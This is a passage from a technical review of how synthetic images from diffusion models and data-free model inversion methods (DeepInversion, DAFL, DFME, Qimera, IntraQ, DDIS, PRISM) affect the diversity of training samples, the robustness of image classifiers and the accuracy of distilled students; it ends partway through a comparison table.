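The scaling law measures generator quality by FID, which mixes fidelity and diversity. Running EDM with fewer denoising steps could make individual images worse, the whole set less varied, or both. The law therefore shows that generators with better FID raise the limit on robustness, but not whether more diverse generators do.

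FID predicted the loss well in these experiments, perhaps because most of the images came from versions of one diffusion model. It did much worse across the seven generators of Sehwag and colleagues. It was also a poor guide when Siedel and colleagues repainted synthetic images in the styles of various paintings. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, repainting about half of the synthetic images raised their FID from 3.32 to 13.06, yet classifiers trained with them became more accurate and more robust. However, Siedel and colleagues tested robustness to blur, noise and other common kinds of damage, not to adversarial attacks.

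Huang and colleagues also suggest that image quality may not be the main reason diffusion images help. They counted how many independent directions in a network's features are needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. The number was 14 after adversarial training on photographs and 11 when diffusion images were added. They link this to earlier evidence that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones, but leave the explanation to future work.

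### Choosing among the samples

Selecting the best images from a generator might raise the limit on the robustness they can provide, without a new generator. Sehwag and colleagues used a discriminator to score six million DDPM images by how close they were to real ones, then sorted them into ten equal groups. Networks trained on the photographs plus one group differed by up to four points in robust accuracy, and the group closest to real images gave the highest accuracy. But choosing the best 10 million of 15 million images, instead of a random 10 million, added only 0.1 points for ResNet-18 and 0.3 for WRN-34-10.

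That score rewards closeness to real images, not variety. Liu and colleagues, who found that generators over-produce typical images, combine the two:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \times \text{diversity} + (1-\alpha)\times \text{fidelity}$$

The fidelity of a synthetic image is the similarity between its features and those of a real image. Its diversity increases as it moves further from that real image in the direction away from typical examples of the class. With α = 0.5, 300,000 selected images gave 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, while random selection needed about 500,000 images to reach the same accuracy.

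Liu and colleagues also looked for the best α with three generators and with sets of 100,000, 300,000 and 500,000 images. For StyleGAN2, the weakest generator, the best α was close to 0, which puts nearly all the weight on fidelity. For the other two, which were more recent diffusion models, giving diversity some weight worked better. With all three generators, the best α increased as the set grew, since adding realistic, typical images helps little once the set contains plenty of them.

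Selecting synthetic images for fidelity alone can lower accuracy. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues added three million synthetic images to the real ones and trained an image classifier from scratch. Accuracy was 73.5% with random selection, 74.0% with their combined score, and only 70.9% when they kept the images that best matched their class label according to CLIP, a network that compares images with text. The CLIP selection favoured typical images. The filter that Gowal and colleagues applied to their BigGAN images may have done similar harm.

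This is some of the most direct evidence that the value of diversity depends on the quality and number of the images. But Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on clean images and on images from other sources, not under adversarial attack. Their method also needs real images for comparison.

### Steering the generator

Another option is to change what the generator produces. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process* (Ouyang, Xie and Cheng, 2023) starts from the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, where the class averages are μ and −μ. It gives the synthetic classes averages of *c*μ and −*c*μ, so a *c* above 1 moves them further apart than the real classes are. The number of synthetic samples its theorem requires is proportional to 1/*c*. In a simulation, a classifier trained only on synthetic data with *c* = 1.5 reached 83.4% robust accuracy,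 compared with 82.4% for one trained on 100 real samples.

Synthetic data can thus be better than real data because the two differ. As *c* rises above 1, the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions grows, but the classifier improves because each sample has a stronger signal relative to its noise. Sehwag and colleagues bound the harm that a gap between the distributions can do, but some gaps do no harm.

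To apply this idea to images, Ouyang and colleagues push the images in a batch apart by adding a term to each denoising step of a diffusion model. The term is meant to make different classes easier to distinguish, which does not necessarily make the images more varied. In their illustration with two Gaussian classes, the guided samples were easier to separate but had much smaller variance.

A comparison of guided and unguided images on CIFAR-10 covered six settings, with two sampling methods and three set sizes. Guidance changed robust accuracy by between −0.12 and +0.71 points, and repeated runs of the same setting varied by up to about 0.3 points. Increasing the number of images had a larger effect. Robust accuracy was 50.4% without synthetic images. With unguided images from the faster sampling method, it rose to 56.3% at 50,000 images and 59.9% at a million, so the first 50,000 images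 added more than the next 950,000.

### Using the generator's features

A diffusion model also contains information that a classifier does not fully learn from the model's images. Huang and colleagues add a little noise to each training image, pass it through the diffusion model, and record the model's internal features. During adversarial training, a small network maps the classifier's features for the attacked image to the diffusion model's features, and the loss falls as the two match more closely. On CIFAR-10, the features came from the same kind of diffusion model that had generated the synthetic images, and it was trained on the same photographs, so the method required no new data.

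With a million synthetic images, this raised the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 from 63.35% to 64.09%. Training for twice as long without the features gave 63.96%. With 20 million synthetic images, the gain was 0.55 points. A vision transformer improved from 71.31% to 72.03% with 50 million. When Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a similar network trained only to classify noisy images, robust accuracy with a million synthetic images fell to 62.62%. The benefit therefore seems to come from learning to generate images, not just from training on noisy ones.

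## Why samples made from a model alone come out alike

The generators discussed so far were all trained on photographs. A developer who has only a trained classifier must get every image from the classifier's responses and the numbers stored inside it. The developer can adjust the pixels of each image directly or train a generator to produce images that the classifier classifies with high confidence. Both methods tend to produce images that resemble one another.

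### Optimising each image from noise

DeepInversion, which Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Dreaming to Distill*, is the best-known way to adjust the pixels directly, and Lee and colleagues built their own method on it. With the CIFAR-10 settings in the original paper, it works as follows:

1. Fill 256 images with random noise and assign each image a class, such as "horse".
2. Run the images through the teacher and compute a loss that measures how far its responses are from its responses to real images.
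3. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels and change the pixels slightly to lower it. The teacher's weights stay fixed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 2,000 times, save the images, and start again with new noise.

An adversarial attack uses the same kind of gradient but stays within a small budget around a real image. Samples made from a model alone have no real image to stay close to, so their pixel values can change freely.

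The loss usually has three terms with fixed weights α₁, α₂ and α₃. In the version that Lee and colleagues give,

$$L = \alpha_1 L_{\text{class}} + \alpha_2 L_{\text{feature}} + \alpha_3 L_{\text{prior}}$$

$$L_{\text{class}} = -\ln p_y(x), \qquad L_{\text{feature}} = \sum_{l}\Big(\|\mu_l(x)-\mu_l^{T}\|_2^2 + \|\sigma_l(x)-\sigma_l^{T}\|_2^2\Big)$$

$$L_{\text{prior}} = \sum_{i,j}\Big(\|x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j}\|_2^2 + \|x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j}\|_2^2\Big)$$

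The class term is low when the teacher gives the assigned class a high probability *p_y*. The statistics term, *L*_feature, compares the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the synthetic batch in each layer *l* with the corresponding statistics, marked *T*, stored in the teacher's batch normalisation layers. The smoothness term, *L*_prior, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels.

Most of the useful information comes from the statistics term. Yin and colleagues used a ResNet-34 teacher with 95.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 student to imitate its outputs on synthetic images. With the class term alone, the student reached 13.61% on real test images, barely better than guessing. Adding penalties on roughness and large pixel values raised this to 29.98%, and adding the statistics term raised it to 91.43%. These are clean accuracies, and the student had no adversarial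 training.

### The class term

If the teacher gives an image a probability of 0.6 for its assigned class, the class loss is 0.51. At a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01. Minimising this loss therefore moves every image away from the boundaries between classes, although some real photographs are ambiguous and lie near those boundaries. Images near a boundary are probably valuable for adversarial training, because they show where small changes should and should not alter the answer.

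Lee and colleagues plotted synthetic CIFAR-10 images made with the class term weighted at 1 and at 0. At 1, the classes were distinct, but the images clustered tightly around the class centres. At 0, the images lost the class information needed to train a student model. The class term is therefore necessary, but it reduces variety within each class.

A test on ImageNet also suggests that such images are too typical. Yin and colleagues synthesised images from a ResNet-50 and tested other networks on them. A ResNet-18, which classifies 69.8% of real ImageNet photographs correctly, assigned 94.4% of the synthetic images to the intended class. They reasonably present this as evidence that the images are not tied to one teacher, but it also means that the images were much easier to classify than photographs.

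### The statistics term

The statistics term compares only the mean and standard deviation of each channel, where a channel is one of the features that a layer computes. Suppose a channel's stored mean is 0 and its stored variance is 9 (a standard deviation of 3). A batch in which the channel alternates between −3 and 3 matches both numbers, and so does a batch with ten values spaced evenly from −4.7 to 4.7. The loss is zero for both batches, although the first contains only two different values.

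A network has many channels, so matching the statistics of all of them at once is harder than this example suggests. But ResNet-20, the smallest CIFAR-10 network that Lee and colleagues used, stores only about 1,500 of these statistics, while a batch of 200 images has 614,400 pixel values. Unlike FID, the statistics term also does not measure which features occur together.

Yin and colleagues also replaced the stored numbers with ones computed from a few randomly chosen training images. With a VGG-11 teacher, the student's accuracy was 61.78% when the numbers came from a single image, 80.94% with 10 images and 83.64% with 100. It was 84.44% with the stored numbers, which summarise the whole training set. A hundred images supply nearly all the information this term uses, so the term can pass on little of the variety in the other 49,900.

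The term also makes batches more alike than real batches are. If 200 independent values come from a distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 9, their average typically differs from zero by about 0.2. Even a realistic batch would therefore have a loss above zero, and the optimiser would remove this natural variation.

Qin, Ding and colleagues (2021) observed this sameness directly in *Diverse Sample Generation*, a paper on quantisation, which shrinks a network by storing its numbers with fewer bits. They compared the values that 256 real ImageNet images and 256 synthetic ones produced inside a ResNet-18. In the channel they plotted, the synthetic values followed the stored mean and variance almost exactly, while the real values were clearly offset from them. The means and standard deviations of individual images were widely scattered for the real images but close together for the synthetic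 ones. An earlier version, *Diversifying Sample Generation for Accurate Data-Free Quantization* (2021), reports that the synthetic images' statistics almost overlapped for one common method, ZeroQ.

Matching stored averages can produce images that blend different kinds of data. In *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied teachers trained on two kinds of data at once, such as CIFAR-10 photographs and digits. The real batches contained images of both kinds, so the stored averages describe the mixture, and a set of blended images can match them. Individual synthetic images did combine features of both kinds. Hong and colleagues attribute this partly to another loss term, which rewards disagreement between teacher and student. Their teachers were also unusual, having been deliberately trained to respond very differently to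 the two kinds of data.

### The smoothness term and the fixed weights

The smoothness term penalises sharp edges more than gradual changes. If brightness jumps from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring pixels, the penalty is 1. If it rises in four steps of 0.25, the penalty is 4 × 0.0625, or 0.25. Fine stripes and fur therefore incur a high penalty, while a uniform grey image incurs none. A strong smoothness term would remove the edges and textures that Rebuffi and colleagues considered important for robustness, but without the term, optimisation tends to fill the image with meaningless noise.

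Fixed loss weights make the samples more alike because every batch minimises the same function. For example, suppose the loss is α₁*x*² + α₂(*x* − 10)². If both weights are 1, optimisation ends at *x* = 5 from any starting point. Changing their ratio would move the solution, which is why Lee and colleagues randomise the weights. A deep network has many solutions instead of one, so the starting noise makes some difference.

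The loss has many solutions, so it permits a varied set of images. But *Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Song and colleagues, 2021) points out that the usual terms do not reward differences between images, so optimisation may repeatedly produce near-duplicates. Yin and colleagues noticed that their ImageNet images had similar colours and backgrounds. They suggested, as one possible reason, that all the images start from the same kind of Gaussian noise. They also saw the style change with the optimisation settings, which supports the idea that fixed settings contribute to the similarity.

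Lee and colleagues tested the effect of fixed weights in two dimensions, where one can see the whole distribution. They trained a four-layer network with batch normalisation on points from several classes, then synthesised new points from it using fixed weights in the style of DeepInversion. Most of the new points fell in the right class regions, but in tight clusters that covered only a small part of the real data. Some landed in the wrong places, probably because the optimiser was given artificial labels. With randomised weights and the same number of points, the synthetic data covered much more of the real distribution.

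This experiment shows that fixed weights can cause clustering even when the data are very simple. It doesn't show how much of the sameness in images comes from fixed weights, because two-dimensional points have no textures or backgrounds for the teacher to ignore. The comparison is also by eye, without a measure of coverage.

### Training a generator against the teacher

Optimising every image separately is slow. Yin and colleagues needed 2,800 GPU-hours for 215,000 ImageNet images, although starting at a lower resolution made this about ten times faster. A generator takes longer to set up, but once trained it can turn any list of random numbers into an image in a single step.

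DAFL, the method of Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks*, adapts the idea of a GAN. In an ordinary GAN, the generator competes with a discriminator that learns to tell its images from real ones. DAFL has no real images, so the teacher takes the discriminator's place and never changes. The generator's loss has three parts:

- The one-hot term is low when the teacher assigns each image to a single class with high confidence.
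- The activation term is low when an image produces strong responses in the teacher's last feature layer, as real images tend to.
- The entropy term is low when a batch is spread evenly over the classes.

After each update of the generator, the student trains on a new batch of its images, with the teacher's outputs as labels.

Chen and colleagues tested every combination of these terms on MNIST:

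| Terms used to train the generator | Student's clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained generator) | 88.01% |
| One-hot | 78.77% |
| Activation | 15.95% |
| Entropy | 88.14% |
| One-hot and activation | 42.07% |
| One-hot and entropy | 97.25% |
| Activation and entropy | 95.53% |
| All three | 98.20% |

Training the generator without the entropy term was worse than not training it. Chen and colleagues explain that the images were then unevenly distributed over the classes. This is a form of generator collapse, in which a generator turns many different random inputs into nearly the same few images.

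The entropy term prevents collapse onto a few classes but not collapse within a class. A generator that made one confidently recognised image of each digit, and repeated the ten images equally often, would have nearly perfect one-hot and entropy terms. The activation term would not help, because it favours whichever images produce the strongest responses. Han, Park and colleagues (2020) found in *Robustness and Diversity Seeking Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* that DAFL's images were too alike within each class. They also found that the one-hot term, which sharpens the teacher's output for each image, conflicts with the entropy term, which flattens the average output. As a result, the loss fluctuates and training becomes unstable.

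A fixed teacher makes collapse harder to escape than it is in an ordinary GAN. If a GAN's generator keeps producing the same horse, the discriminator can learn that this horse is fake and give it a lower score, which forces the generator to change. Because DAFL's teacher is fixed, it gives the same horse the same high score every time.

Requesting specific classes does not fully solve the problem. In *IDEAL*, Zhang, Chen and Lyu (2022) requested each class with equal probability, but the generated images were still unevenly distributed across the classes. According to *Conditional Generative Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2021), a generator given the class label along with its random input easily produces images dominated by the class's most prominent feature.

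### A generator that follows the student's mistakes

Other methods keep the generator moving by rewarding disagreement. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) developed DFME to copy a model that they could only query. The student *S* learns to match the teacher *T* on the images of the generator *G*, while the generator learns to make images on which the two differ:

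$$\min_{S}\max_{G}\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_{k}\big|T_k(G(z)) - S_k(G(z))\big|\Big]$$

Here *z* is the random input, and *T_k* and *S_k* are the scores for class *k* before the networks convert them to probabilities. DFME cannot compute gradients through the teacher, so it estimates them by changing the images slightly and recording how the outputs change.

The generator can no longer keep succeeding by repeating one image of a horse. Once the student matches the teacher on that image, the disagreement disappears and the generator has to produce something else. Truong and colleagues describe this as chasing "a moving target". With 20 million queries, their CIFAR-10 student reached 92% of the teacher's accuracy.

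This variety is spread over time, however, and the student may forget earlier images. In *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) trained a student with a more recent method of this kind. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. They attribute such swings to the generator, whose images change with every update. A developer without real data cannot tell which version of the student is best. Disagreement can also be high on images that look nothing like photographs, so seeking it may increase both variety and the distribution gap.

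When Lee and colleagues adapted DFME for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy stayed below 0.1% for all three of their networks. They suspect that this and similar methods did not benefit from larger networks because their samples had limited diversity. But clean accuracy was only 10% to 14%, close to guessing. Training had failed altogether, so this result is weak evidence about diversity.

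### Good clean accuracy despite poor images

Many of these methods were designed to train accurate students, and high clean accuracy does not prove that their images are varied. Truong and colleagues obtained over 84% accuracy on SVHN with completely random inputs. The same approach fails on CIFAR-10, where Chen and colleagues reached 14.89% with random noise and 92.22% with DAFL.

Even on CIFAR-10, a student can learn well from unnatural images. The student in *Conditional Generative Data-free Knowledge Distillation* reached 95.19% accuracy, although the generator's images conveyed the meaning of a class more than they looked like photographs. Using several generators may also add little accuracy. In *Large-Scale Generative Data-Free Distillation* (2020), doing so raised a student's accuracy on CIFAR-100 only from 76.42% to 77.02%. Repetitive images may therefore matter little for ordinary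 accuracy and still limit robustness, as shared errors did in the Gaussian model.

### What the teacher does not need to keep

A better loss can recover only the variety that the teacher's weights still contain, and a classifier can discard much of the variety in its training data. Suppose one feature separates horses from dogs and another records which way the animal faces. Direction does not affect the label, so the final layer can give the second feature zero weight. The class term is then the same for a horse seen from the side and one seen from the front. Earlier layers may still respond to direction, but a network can classify horses perfectly without preserving how often each view occurred.

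Yin and colleagues suggest this as another reason for the similar backgrounds in their synthetic images. The bears had detailed heads and the birds had the right plumage, but the backgrounds were mostly simplified to green for grass or blue for water. The teacher had presumably learned to give the animal more weight than the setting.

Yet the teacher sometimes contains variety that ordinary inversion does not recover. When Yin and colleagues added a loss term that rewards disagreement between teacher and student, hands began to appear in the images for the ImageNet class "hand-held computer". The teacher had learned that hands often accompany such devices, but inversion with the usual loss had not reproduced them. Some of the sameness therefore comes from the inversion method rather than from a loss of information.

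### Can the teacher reveal its training images?

Trained networks can leak individual training samples, which seems to contradict the idea that they discard variety within a class. A developer who could recover the original images from the weights would have enough diverse data.

The evidence from inversion supports less optimism. According to Yin and colleagues, earlier attacks that reconstructed images of a class worked only on shallow networks or with extra information. They also compared their synthetic images of hand-held computers with the nearest real images, as measured by the teacher's features. The synthetic images were visibly different, which they take as a sign that the method captures the distribution instead of copying training images. They checked only one class by eye, so the comparison cannot rule out copies elsewhere.

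A model can leak enough training images to breach privacy without leaking enough to make samples diverse. One recovered hospital scan would be a serious breach, but training a robust student takes thousands of varied images. Small networks don't have room for that many. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, which take up 1.1 megabytes at four bytes each. The CIFAR-10 training images take up 154 megabytes, so the weights could hold at most about 350 of the 50,000 images uncompressed. This limit doesn't rule out storage in WRN-28-10, the largest network Lee and colleagues used, whose 36.5 million weights take up about 146 megabytes. But having enough room doesn't mean that the network stores the images or that anyone can extract them.

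If the data were withheld to protect privacy, successfully reconstructing them would also defeat that purpose. Lee and colleagues think their images are too hard to recognise to expose anyone directly, but they caution that an attacker might compare a person's image with the synthetic set to guess whether that image was in the training data.

### Larger teachers

Larger teachers produce more recognisable images. Lee and colleagues could make out dogs, aeroplanes and frogs among the images from their larger CIFAR-10 networks. They argue that small networks learn poorer representations, which give the optimiser less information for synthesising images. With ResNet-20 as the teacher, fewer than 20,000 synthetic images gave hardly any robustness.

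For all three networks, the benefit of additional images levelled off at around 50,000 to 60,000, in tests with up to 100,000, but Sehwag and colleagues saw robustness keep rising up to ten million StyleGAN images. This fits the idea that images made from a classifier alone start to repeat one another sooner, although the two experiments also used different training methods.

It is less clear that larger teachers produce more diverse images. With fixed loss weights and a perturbation budget of 4/255, Lee and colleagues report:

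| Dataset | Teacher | Recall | Coverage | JSD (lower is better) | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 0.400 | 0.107 | 0.355 | 14.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 0.658 | 0.136 | 0.310 | 27.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 0.535 | 0.101 | 0.253 | 36.34% |
| SVHN | ResNet-20 | 0.801 | 0.230 | 0.353 | 41.03% |
| SVHN | ResNet-56 | 0.821 | 0.218 | 0.342 | 54.38% |
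| SVHN | WRN-28-10 | 0.246 | 0.147 | 0.254 | 59.99% |

Coverage is far below the value of about 0.97 expected of a perfect generator when the two sets are the same size. On both datasets, the largest teacher gave the lowest coverage and the most robust student. Only the JSD improves steadily as the teacher gets larger, which suggests that larger teachers produce different kinds of image in more realistic proportions.

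However, the images may explain little of the gain in robustness. Each student had the same architecture as its teacher and started from the teacher's weights, so larger teachers had larger students. Larger networks usually become more robust even when they train on the same data. Isolating the effect of the images would require training the same student on images from each of the three teachers.

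## Diversification techniques from distillation and quantisation

Most attempts to make data-free samples more varied come from research on compressing models. In distillation, a student, often smaller than the teacher, learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs. In quantisation, the student is a copy of the teacher with its numbers stored in fewer bits, and it trains briefly to recover the accuracy lost to rounding. At 4 bits, for example, a number can take only 16 values. In both fields, the aim is a student as accurate as the teacher on clean images.

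### Rewarding differences between samples

If a generator's images are too alike, a developer can add a loss term that penalises similarity. Han and colleagues did this in RDSKD, which builds on DAFL. The generator *G* turns two random inputs, *z* and *z′*, into images, and the teacher *T* gives each image a list of class probabilities. The new term is

$$L_{\text{distance}} = \frac{\|T(G(z))-T(G(z'))\|_2}{\|G(z)-G(z')\|_2}$$

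The loss is low when two images differ greatly in their pixels but get similar probabilities from the teacher. Suppose two images are 5 apart in pixel values. If the teacher gives one a probability of 1 for horse and the other a probability of 1 for dog, its outputs are 1.41 apart and the loss is 1.41/5, or 0.28. If both are horses and the outputs are only 0.1 apart, the loss is 0.1/5, or 0.02. The term therefore mainly rewards variety within a class, which DAFL's entropy term does not measure.

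This reward can work against realism. A teacher may ignore the direction a horse faces, but it may also ignore patterns that no photograph contains, and the distance term rewards both kinds of difference equally. Han and colleagues are more concerned with the conflict between DAFL's one-hot and entropy terms. To keep one from improving at the other's expense, they penalise increases exponentially:

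$$L_G = e^{L_{\text{one-hot}} - L'_{\text{one-hot}}} + e^{L_{\text{entropy}} - L'_{\text{entropy}}} + L_{\text{distance}}$$

The primed values are the losses from the previous round of training. If the one-hot loss rises by 1 and the entropy loss falls by 1, the one-hot term goes from 1 to 2.72, while the entropy term goes from 1 to only 0.37. The total rises by 1.09, so minimising the sum discourages this trade.

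With a ResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, RDSKD reached 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.4% for DAFL. The gap widened when the generator's learning rate was ten times higher, with RDSKD still reaching 89.5% while DAFL fell to 82.0%. The "robustness" in the paper's title refers to this stability, not to resistance to adversarial attacks. Comparisons with other methods are less reliable. DeepInversion reached only 35.1% in these tests, although Yin and colleagues had reported 91.43% for the same pair of architectures.

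More diverse images did not always train a better student. Han and colleagues measured diversity with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. The CIFAR-10 images with the highest score came from a DAFL run whose student reached only 82.0% accuracy. On MNIST, however, the loss of diversity clearly harmed the student. When DAFL's generator trained for 600 rounds instead of 20, its LPIPS score fell from 0.042 to 0.016 and the student's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 66.0%. With RDSKD, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

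Fang and colleagues avoid raw pixel distances. They define diversity as how easily one can tell the images in a set apart, and they train a small network to do this while the images are still taking shape. Their method, contrastive model inversion, makes one batch at a time:

1. Start a new generator, which will produce only this batch.
2. Generate the images and make an altered copy of each, for example by cropping it.
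3. Compare each image with its own copy and with other images, including some from earlier batches.
4. Update the generator, its random inputs and the small network to lower the usual inversion loss plus a contrastive loss. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then store the finished batch.

The contrastive loss is

$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -\mathbb{E}_i\left[\ln\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(x_i,x_i^{+})/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathrm{sim}(x_i,x_j^{-})/\tau)}\right]$$

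Here sim is the cosine similarity between the small network's outputs, *x*ᵢ⁺ is the altered copy, the *x*ⱼ⁻ are the other images, and τ controls how strongly similarities count. With τ = 1, a single other image, and a similarity of 0.9 between an image and its copy, the loss is −0.1 if the other image's similarity is 0.8, and falls to −0.8 if it is 0.1. Because the comparison includes stored images, a new batch that repeats an old one gets a high loss.

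On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 student reached 94.84%, close to the 95.20% of the same network trained on real images. In a harder test with a much smaller student, accuracy was 90.01% with the full method and 85.97% without the contrastive loss, which promotes diversity. On CIFAR-100, the loss added 1.5 points. Replacing the generator with direct pixel updates lowered accuracy more than removing the loss did, so the gain over earlier methods does not come from the contrastive loss alone.

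The contrastive loss also brought the images closer to real ones. With features from an early layer of the feature network, which capture simple patterns, the FID fell from 0.713 to 0.140 at the highest weight tested. With features from the final pooling layer, it fell only from 77.49 to 62.63, compared with 29.3 for a GAN trained on real images. The FID reflects both fidelity and diversity, so either may explain the student's higher accuracy.

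### Samples near class boundaries

Diverse images can still miss the regions that matter most for training a student model. Choi, Hong and colleagues (2021) suspected in *Qimera* that data-free samples rarely lie near the boundaries between classes, because the usual loss rewards images that clearly belong to one class.

They tested this by adding 1,500 real photographs, or 3% of the training set, to the synthetic images when fine-tuning a 4-bit ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 63.39% with synthetic images alone. Adding photographs that the original network classified confidently raised it to 63.91%, while adding photographs for which that network gave no class a probability above 0.25 raised it to 65.75%. Fine-tuning on the original data gave 68.28%, so the second set closed almost half the gap between synthetic and original data. This is good evidence that the kind of sample matters,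 since both sets contained real images and were the same size.

Qimera tries to produce such images without real data. Its generator has a learned code *E_y* for each class, which it normally adds to random noise *z*. For some images, it blends the codes of two classes instead:

$$\hat{x} = G\big(z + \lambda E_{y_1} + (1-\lambda)E_{y_2}\big), \qquad \hat{y} = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)y_2$$

Given the codes for cat and dog and λ = 0.5, the generator makes an image intended to lie halfway between the classes, labelled half cat and half dog. The method can also blend more than two codes. To make the blends more natural, Choi, Hong and colleagues take the initial codes from the weights of the original network's last layer and pass them through an additional learned layer.

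Blending codes worked better than blending finished images. On CIFAR-10 at 4 bits, applying Mixup to the synthetic images lowered accuracy from 90.25% to 88.69%, while Qimera's blended codes raised it to 91.26%. The original network also treated Mixup images as partly belonging to unrelated classes, which hardly happened with images from blended codes. Feeding the generator stronger noise is simpler, but *Supplementary Materials for Qimera* reports little benefit from it.

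Qimera's largest gain was on ImageNet, where the accuracy of a 4-bit ResNet-50 rose from 52.12% to 66.25%, compared with 77.73% before quantisation. The best setting blended 500 class codes. With random weights like Qimera's, the largest weight is typically only about 2.5% of the total. Such images can hardly mark the boundary between two particular classes, so part of the gain may come from more general variety.

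Later quantisation methods also aimed to produce informative samples. *SynQ* (2026) describes several, including HAST, which generates difficult samples and makes them even harder during fine-tuning, and AdaSG, in which the generator and the quantised network compete.

### Spread within a class

Real images can be better for adjusting a quantised network even though they match the teacher's stored statistics less closely than synthetic images do, as *Diversifying Sample Generation for Accurate Data-Free Quantization* points out. Its method, DSG, therefore relaxes the statistics term and varies the loss from sample to sample. Zhong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *IntraQ*, measured how much variety such methods produce. They ran 5,120 images through a ResNet-18 and averaged the cosine distance between the features of images in the same class. They then used the images to fine-tune a 4-bit version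 of the network on ImageNet:

| Images | Average distance within a class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.44 | 67.89% |
| ZeroQ with a class term | 0.17 | 63.38% |
| DSG with a class term | 0.19 | 63.11% |
| IntraQ | 0.42 | 66.47% |

Relaxing the statistics barely increased the spread and did not improve accuracy. IntraQ came close to real data on both spread and accuracy by making three changes to model inversion.

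- For half of the updates, it crops a random part of the image, enlarges it to full size and adjusts only those pixels. Objects therefore appear at different sizes and positions.
- It keeps each image's features within a certain range of distances from the centre of its class.
- It asks the teacher for a random probability, for example between 0.9 and 1, instead of complete certainty. This leaves room for less typical images.

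The distance rule uses the cosine distance *D* between an image's features and its class centre:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max(\lambda_l - D,\, 0) + \max(D - \lambda_u,\, 0)$$

On ImageNet, the limits λ_l and λ_u were 0.3 and 0.8. An image at a distance of 0.1 gets a penalty of 0.2 for being too typical, one at 0.5 gets none, and one at 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.1 for being too far away.

Cropping produced most of the gain. On its own, it raised accuracy from 63.38% to 66.14%, while the distance rule alone reached 63.77% and the random probabilities 63.60%. This suggests that variety in what the images show matters more than forcing their features apart. It also makes the distance of 0.42 less impressive, because IntraQ directly controls a closely related distance in the same network, and images can be as spread out as real ones but in the wrong directions.

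### Randomness inside the generator

*NAYER* (2023) replaces the generator's random noise input with an embedding of the class name from a pretrained language model. The embedding gives the generator a meaningful starting point and information about how classes relate, but it is always the same for a given class. A layer with random weights, the "noisy layer", therefore supplies the variety. A single noisy layer can produce several images, which makes generation faster.

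The results depend strongly on the number of classes. On the ten-class Imagenette, He and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 that reached 92.8% with NAYER's images and 92.5% with the real ones. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the student reached 38.6% with NAYER, compared with 69.7% with real photographs. Part of this gap comes from the smaller size of the synthetic set, which had 140,000 images while the real one had 1.28 million. But on a subset with 100 classes, where the two sets were the same size, NAYER was still 11.3 points behind.

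### Variety from a pretrained diffusion model

Text-to-image diffusion models can draw objects in many settings because they were trained on enormous collections of captioned images. *When Model Knowledge meets Diffusion Model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes DDIS, a method that uses one such model, Stable Diffusion. A short prompt such as "a dog" does not specify the breeds or styles in the teacher's training data, so DDIS uses the teacher to steer the diffusion model.

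At every denoising step, it decodes the unfinished image, runs it through the teacher and compares its statistics with those in the batch normalisation layers. It then shifts the image to reduce the difference:

$$\tilde{z}_t = z_t - \eta\,\nabla_{z_t} L_{\text{feature}}\big(D(z_t)\big)$$

Here *z_t* is the compressed image at step *t*, *D* is the decoder, η is the strength of the shift, and *L*_feature is a version of the statistics term from DeepInversion. DDIS also learns an artificial word for each class, adds it to the prompt, and adjusts it until the teacher classifies the finished image as the intended class. This corrects errors such as drawing a tiger for the ImageNet class "tiger cat".

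With 100,000 synthetic ImageNet images, a ResNet-18 student reached 41.68% accuracy, compared with 4.67% for DeepInversion, 33.02% for Stable Diffusion without the teacher's guidance, and 43.30% for real data. He et al. reached 69.7% with real data and the same architecture, so a better training procedure might widen the small gap between real and synthetic images.

Much of the variety comes from Stable Diffusion itself. On a collection of paintings, recall was 0.0004 for DeepInversion, 0.257 for Stable Diffusion alone and 0.321 for DDIS. These scores use an older definition of recall than the one based on neighbourhoods. On ImageNet, recall rose from 0.09 with DeepInversion to 0.77 with DDIS. DDIS performed poorly on sketches, and its guidance works only if the teacher has batch normalisation layers.

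PRISM, the method of He and colleagues, also varies the prompts. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, writes several scene descriptions for each class, and PRISM combines each with several styles, such as oil painting or cartoon. Ten descriptions and five styles would give 50 prompts. To keep the images close to the teacher's training data, PRISM uses the stored statistics and an energy function:

$$E(x) = -\alpha \ln\sum_i \exp\big(T_i(x)/\alpha\big)$$

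The *Tᵢ* are the teacher's scores before it converts them to probabilities, and α is a constant. The energy is low when at least one score is high, which is more common for images like those the teacher trained on. The guidance multiplies this energy by the score for the intended class. It starts only after the image has begun to take shape, because starting earlier caused collapse and visible flaws.

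He and colleagues compared PRISM with three inversion methods (contrastive model inversion, Fast50 and NAYER) and two earlier diffusion methods, DM-KD and GenQ, using ResNet-18 students:

| Training images | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 92.5% | 83.4% | 69.7% |
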